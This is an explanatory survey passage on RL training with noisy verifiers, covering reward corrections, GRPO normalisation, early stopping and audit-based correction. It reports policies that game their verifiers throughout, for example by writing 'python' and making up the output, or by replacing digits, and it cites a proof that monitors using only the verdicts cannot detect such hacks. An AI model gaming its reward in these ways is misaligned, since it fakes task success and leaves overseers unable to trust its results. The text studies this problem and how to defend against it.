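GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the correction completely. In a group of four with two acceptances, the corrected rewards in the example are 1.5, 1.5, −0.17 and −0.17. Their average is 0.67 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as without the correction. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both point this out. The same happens with any correction that multiplies all rewards by a positive number and adds a constant.

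Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, leaves only the factor 1/J:

r̂ᵢ − average of r̂ = (r̃ᵢ − average of r̃) / J.

This is true of every response in every group, not just on average, so with uniform error rates the correction has the same effect on the reward term as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. If training includes a KL penalty, the correction also restores the balance between reward and penalty that a perfect verifier would give. The Adam optimiser mostly removes the change in step size, leaving only this change in balance.

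El Mansouri and colleagues still measured large gains with Dr. GRPO when they repeated their runs on grade-school mathematics, using the known flip rates to correct the rewards.

| False positive rate, false negative rate | Reward term multiplied by | Gain, Qwen3-0.6B (points) | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 1.25 | +0.7 | +10.4 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | +1.8 | +11.2 |
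| 0.2, 0.3 | 2 | +4.7 | +15.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 3.33 | +6.1 | +4.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | +8.0 | +3.6 |

Qwen's gains are what we would expect if the correction acted as a larger learning rate. Noisier runs fall further behind in a fixed number of passes, so they gain more from larger steps. Llama's gains don't fit this explanation as well, since multiplying the reward term by 1.25 raised its accuracy by more than 10 points and took it almost five points above the clean run. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. But the original learning rate may have been too low for Llama, in which case the clean run would have benefited from a larger one too. An uncorrected noisy run with the learning rate multiplied by 1/J would be the obvious control.

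#### Restoring the weights of different prompts

With full GRPO, a correction can do more than rescale the whole update, because noise can weaken the signal far more on prompts the policy nearly always solves than on prompts it solves half the time. El Mansouri and colleagues restore the original weights by dividing the centred corrected rewards by an estimate of the clean standard deviation. To get this estimate, they take the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the variance the flips are expected to add.

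This estimate is unreliable in small groups. With both error rates at 0.2, a verifier should reject about a fifth of the responses even if all are correct. If it rejects only one in 16, the estimated clean variance is 0.17 − 0.44 = −0.27, but a variance can't be negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive number, which then determines the size of the advantages.

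Tests of the method used two reward models, which are language models that score responses, as verifiers for Qwen3-0.6B. To estimate the error rates, 20% of the training problems were set aside, and the numbers in half of the correct answers were altered to create wrong ones. The estimates were ρ⁺ = 0.216 and ρ⁻ = 0.324 for one reward model, and ρ⁺ = 0.020 and ρ⁻ = 0.392 for the other.

| Rewards | First reward model | Second reward model |
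|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Corrected, divided by their own standard deviation | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Corrected, divided by the estimated clean standard deviation | 79.1% | 75.2% |

By El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra, the first two rows describe the same update. The 3.7-point difference between them for the first reward model therefore probably reflects chance variation between runs, rather than harm from correcting the rewards without adjusting the variance, as the paper concludes. That difference is larger than either of the full method's gains, which are 2.7 and 2.8 points.

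With Dr. GRPO, correcting for the same reward models' errors raised Qwen's score by 2.3 points with each reward model, and Llama's by 4.5 and 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The estimated error rates might not hold for the policy's own mistakes, which may be harder to recognise than answers with altered numbers. With Dr. GRPO, though, a wrong estimate changes only the size of the updates if the estimated J is positive.

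A more ambitious correction, which El Mansouri and colleagues leave to future work, would use separate error rates for each kind of prompt. In the earlier example with arithmetic and word problems, dividing each prompt's reward by that prompt's J would restore the correct ranking of the two policies. This correction can't repair a wrong answer key, where J is negative, unless someone knows the key is wrong, and they could then replace the key or drop the prompt instead.

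### A correction that needs only the false negative rate

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which doesn't require the false positive rate. It multiplies the gradient of log π(y | x) by +ρ⁻ if the verifier accepts the response and by −(1 − ρ⁻) if it rejects it. With ρ⁻ = 0.3, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. For a correct response, they average to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. For an incorrect response, with ρ⁺ = 0.1, they average to 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. On average, training therefore acts only on incorrect responses, making them less likely. This makes correct responses more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

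But the two weights are the verifier's reward minus the constant 1 − ρ⁻. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, whatever the constant is. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the choice of constant still matters in practice because of clipping, small batches and the KL penalty.

If the verifier rejects every response in a group, GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction pushes all of them down with a weight of −0.7. These pushes average out to zero, but in any one update they make the sampled responses less likely, which may lead the policy to sample others. Cai and colleagues also don't divide by the group's standard deviation, because doing so after subtracting the group average would cancel the correction. Their comparison with ordinary GRPO therefore changes both the normalisation and the correction.

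#### Estimating the rate by appeals

To estimate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise false negatives. Dividing the number it overturns by the share sampled gives an estimate of all false negatives, and

ρ⁻ ≈ (estimated false negatives) / (estimated false negatives + accepted responses).

They smooth the result over successive updates. In the hand-graded sample near the beginning, the verifier accepted 46 responses and rejected 54, six of them wrongly. If the appeals check a third of the rejections and overturn two, that scales to six wrong rejections overall, and the estimated share of correct responses rejected is 6/(6 + 46) = 11.5%. The true share is 6/(6 + 34) = 15%, because 12 of the accepted responses were wrong and the formula treats them as correct. This does little harm with rule-based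 mathematics checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers.

The table gives Cai and colleagues' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. In the row for appeals alone, answers whose rejections are overturned earn a reward, but training uses no forward correction.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
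| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rule-based checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. But with eight attempts per problem, the smaller Qwen model did no better with the correction than without it (42.4 against 42.6). Appeals alone lowered the average in three of the four models, probably because the small verifier also overturned some correct rejections. Using such a verifier to estimate an error rate seems safer than letting it award rewards.

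#### Noise that depends on the format

Cai and colleagues also tested noise that violates their assumption of constant error rates. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Without a correction, the smaller Qwen model averaged 17.6, which is worse than before training. The backward correction raised this to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9, although neither took the format into account.

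These results are hard to attribute to the estimated error rates. J was 0.75 in the easy formats and 0.35 in the difficult ones, and most models trained with similar rates of random errors improved without any correction. The uncorrected run may have failed for another reason that the change in normalisation fixed. The corrections also worked with inaccurate error rates. Performance barely changed when Cai and colleagues used the wrong ρ⁻ in the forward correction. The backward correction got worse only when they overestimated the rates, which makes the updates larger.

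### Errors that rescaling cannot repair

Neither correction can distinguish a correct response from a wrong one that contains a trigger, because both responses enter the formula as r̃ = 1. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias is the covariance between the correction's weights and the gradients of log π(y | x) among responses that are equally correct. If the only wrong answers the verifier accepts are those containing "python", the corrected update still favours them over other wrong answers. Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a verifier that is harder to fool, or with error rates that depend on the response.

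Wrong answer keys cause a similar failure. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with half the keys wrong, and gave the forward correction the true noise rates to test it at its best. If ρ⁻ is 0.5, the correction gives accepted responses a weight of +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5 on every prompt. On prompts with a wrong key, these weights still reward the wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang compared the forward correction with Dr. GRPO and three methods that change clipping or sampling. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. The forward correction also gave no consistent improvement on the database queries with natural annotation errors. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected queries, and one 120-billion-parameter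 model did significantly worse with it than with ordinary GRPO. Zhu and Kang attribute the failure to errors that depend on the question, since the correction assumes that errors do not.

### Stopping before the errors take over

Early stopping relies on networks learning the rule before they memorise the wrong labels, as Liu and colleagues' image classifier did. Stopping training at the right moment keeps the rule and avoids memorising most of the errors. Tracking accuracy on held-out examples can help find that moment. Under symmetric noise, the held-out labels can be noisy too, because the model's rate of disagreement with them rises with its true error.

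In RLVR, the verifier's reward on held-out prompts can play the same role if the errors are misprints in answer keys. Memorising one wrong key doesn't help a policy match a wrong key on another prompt, so the held-out reward falls if memorising reduces the policy's general skill. But the held-out reward can't reveal a trigger that also works on new prompts. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement experiment, the verifier accepted nearly all responses to test prompts although few were correct, so stopping at the highest held-out reward would have selected a policy that almost always cheated.

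Early stopping then needs an outside measure of correctness, such as the medical benchmark on which Mahmoud and colleagues' policy peaked at step 200. It also helps only if the policy improves before it deteriorates. Zhu and Kang stopped training on random integer keys after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed by then, but accuracy still ended below the untrained model's.

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that lets training continue. They average the network's earlier outputs into a target t for each example and add λ · log(1 − p · t) to the loss, where p · t measures how closely the current prediction p matches the target. If the network classified a mislabelled photograph correctly early on, this term counteracts the later push towards the wrong label. It also keeps the network learning from correctly labelled examples, whose ordinary gradients have almost vanished by then.

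The closest counterpart for a policy is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The best policy under a KL penalty keeps correct and triggered responses in the same ratio as that earlier version. The penalty can therefore slow the spread of a trigger, but it provides no information about which accepted responses are right.

### Selecting examples by their loss

Other methods try to find the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues explain that early in training, a network usually has a higher loss on mislabelled examples. If it is 90% confident that a photograph shows a cat, the loss is about 0.1 for the label "cat" and at least 2.3 for any other label. Small-loss selection therefore trains only on examples with a low loss. In a version called co-teaching, two networks choose each other's training examples.

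The method needs a recorded label and an independent prediction to compare it with. Verifier reward doesn't supply this pair, because the verdict applies to a response that the policy wrote. Suppose the verifier rejects all 16 responses to a prompt. The policy may have given 16 different wrong answers to a hard problem, or the same correct answer 16 times to a problem with a misprinted key. The rewards are identical, but a designer could tell the cases apart by looking at the answers, since agreement among them would cast doubt on the key. This check fails when the model tends to make the same mistake as the key, as with Zhu and Kang's wrong keys.

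Another drawback of selecting prompts by their pass rate is that it would discard the hard problems that the policy could still learn from, since a high pass rate is the nearest equivalent of a low loss. Liu and colleagues describe the same drawback in supervised learning, where the selected examples tend to be easy ones with small gradients. Selecting by pass rate would also keep prompts that the policy passes by using a trigger.

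Dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose verdicts all agree, is a weaker form of selection. It removes prompts with a wrong answer key that the policy never matches, but those prompts contribute nothing to GRPO anyway. Two of the methods that Zhu and Kang tested use dynamic sampling, and neither compensated for the wrong keys.

### What verdicts alone can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that these difficulties have a common cause. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. The verdicts are the only evidence about correctness in the complete record of a training run, even though the record also contains every prompt, response, parameter, probability and gradient.

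An observer who sees only this record knows that every rejected response is wrong, but can't tell whether the accepted responses are all correct or include some hacks. The training algorithm uses the verdicts and never the true rewards, so the record has the same distribution in both cases. Any monitor that relies only on the record therefore raises an alarm equally often whether or not there are hacks. Im and Grigas's lower bound for learning without clean samples uses the same kind of argument.

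Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help to identify them. For any monitor and any accepted response, Moya and colleagues construct a world with hacks in which the monitor mislabels that response with probability at least one half.

No method can use the record to guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses. Suppose the verifier accepts both 79.637 and 79.6 as answers to the sum at the beginning, and an adjustment makes 79.6 less likely. This removes hacks if only 79.637 is correct, but it removes correct responses if only 79.6 is correct. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help to determine which answer is correct. The same limit applies to KL penalties and other regularisation, because they use only the policy and the verifier.

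The theorems assume that nothing is known about accepted responses beyond the verifier's verdicts. In practice, an engineer can use knowledge of the task to recalculate a sum or recognise that a program has overwritten its own tests. The theorems therefore don't rule out detecting hacks, but any method that succeeds must use information besides the verdicts.

### Using audits to reduce hacks

Moya and colleagues propose to get this extra information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. In the earlier notation, s is the share of correct responses, h the share of hacks and q = s + h the acceptance rate. Ordinary training moves the parameters along ∇q. In projected audit correction, Moya and colleagues estimate ∇h from the audited hacks, remove the part that points along ∇q, and subtract a multiple of what remains from the ordinary update. Without the removal step,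 the subtraction can make correct responses less likely or rejected ones more likely.

Take a single prompt with 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, each with its own logit. In the order correct, hacked, rejected, the gradients are

∇q = (0.12, 0.12, −0.24),
∇h = (−0.09, 0.21, −0.12).

Subtracting ∇h directly would raise the rejected response's logit by 0.12. To remove the part of ∇h that points along ∇q, we subtract half of ∇q, which leaves (−0.15, 0.15, 0). The correction moves the logits in the opposite direction, by λ(0.15, −0.15, 0), where λ is the correction's strength. This raises the correct response's logit, lowers the hack's by the same amount, and leaves the rejected response's unchanged.

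Because the correction is perpendicular to ∇q, it doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Any probability it removes from hacks must therefore go to correct responses. In this example, ordinary training increases h at a rate of 0.0432 and the correction reduces it at a rate of 0.045λ, so hacks become less common when λ is above 0.96.

This guarantee requires audits that cover all the hacks the policy produces. Moya and colleagues also bound the hacked share w over a whole period of training:

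w(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · w(0) + (D/4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks from ordinary training, and κ measures how effective the correction is. The effect of the initial hacked share fades, but continuing pressure leaves a remainder of at most D/(4λκ). The bound requires κ to stay above zero throughout. In the single-prompt example, ∇h shrinks as hacks become rare, which weakens the correction, so the bound doesn't guarantee that hacks disappear completely.

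The assumption that the verifier produces no false negatives also matters. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, the share of those responses can fall by more than the share of accepted correct responses rises. Overall accuracy may then fall even as hacks decline.

On the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% correct responses. With the method, 97.2% of responses to new prompts were correct after training when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% were correct when each accepted response had a one in four chance of an audit. Incomplete audits can work because a correction learned from some copied hints also discourages copying the others.

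The result with full audits is less surprising, because with no false negatives, checking every accepted response is as good as having a perfect verifier. Even the reduced rate is a lot of work if people do the checking, since a policy with high acceptance would need almost a quarter of its output audited. The experiment also had favourable conditions: a single kind of hack, exact audits and a starting model trained on demonstrations that were 30% correct. Moya and colleagues leave limited and inaccurate audits to future work.

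### Alternating with a true verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler way to use feedback that is hard to obtain. They trained with the faulty arithmetic verifiers for most steps and switched to the exact verifier at regular intervals.

When the faulty verifier alone caused a plateau, using the exact verifier at every tenth step mostly fixed this, and training looked more like a delayed run. In most cases the policy still learned the trigger and the faulty verifier's false positive rate rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once the faulty verifier accepts everything, all advantages on its steps are zero, so the policy learns almost entirely from the steps with the exact verifier. A delay is therefore expected, because only one step in ten provides useful feedback.

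The same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse in accuracy of the policy that learned to write "python" and make up the output. Using the exact verifier at every second step prevented the collapse. A correct answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer with "python" earns an average of 0.9 under the first schedule and 0.5 under the second. Correct answers therefore earn more on average under both schedules, but with nine faulty steps in a row, the policy can lose most of its correct reasoning before the next step with the exact verifier.
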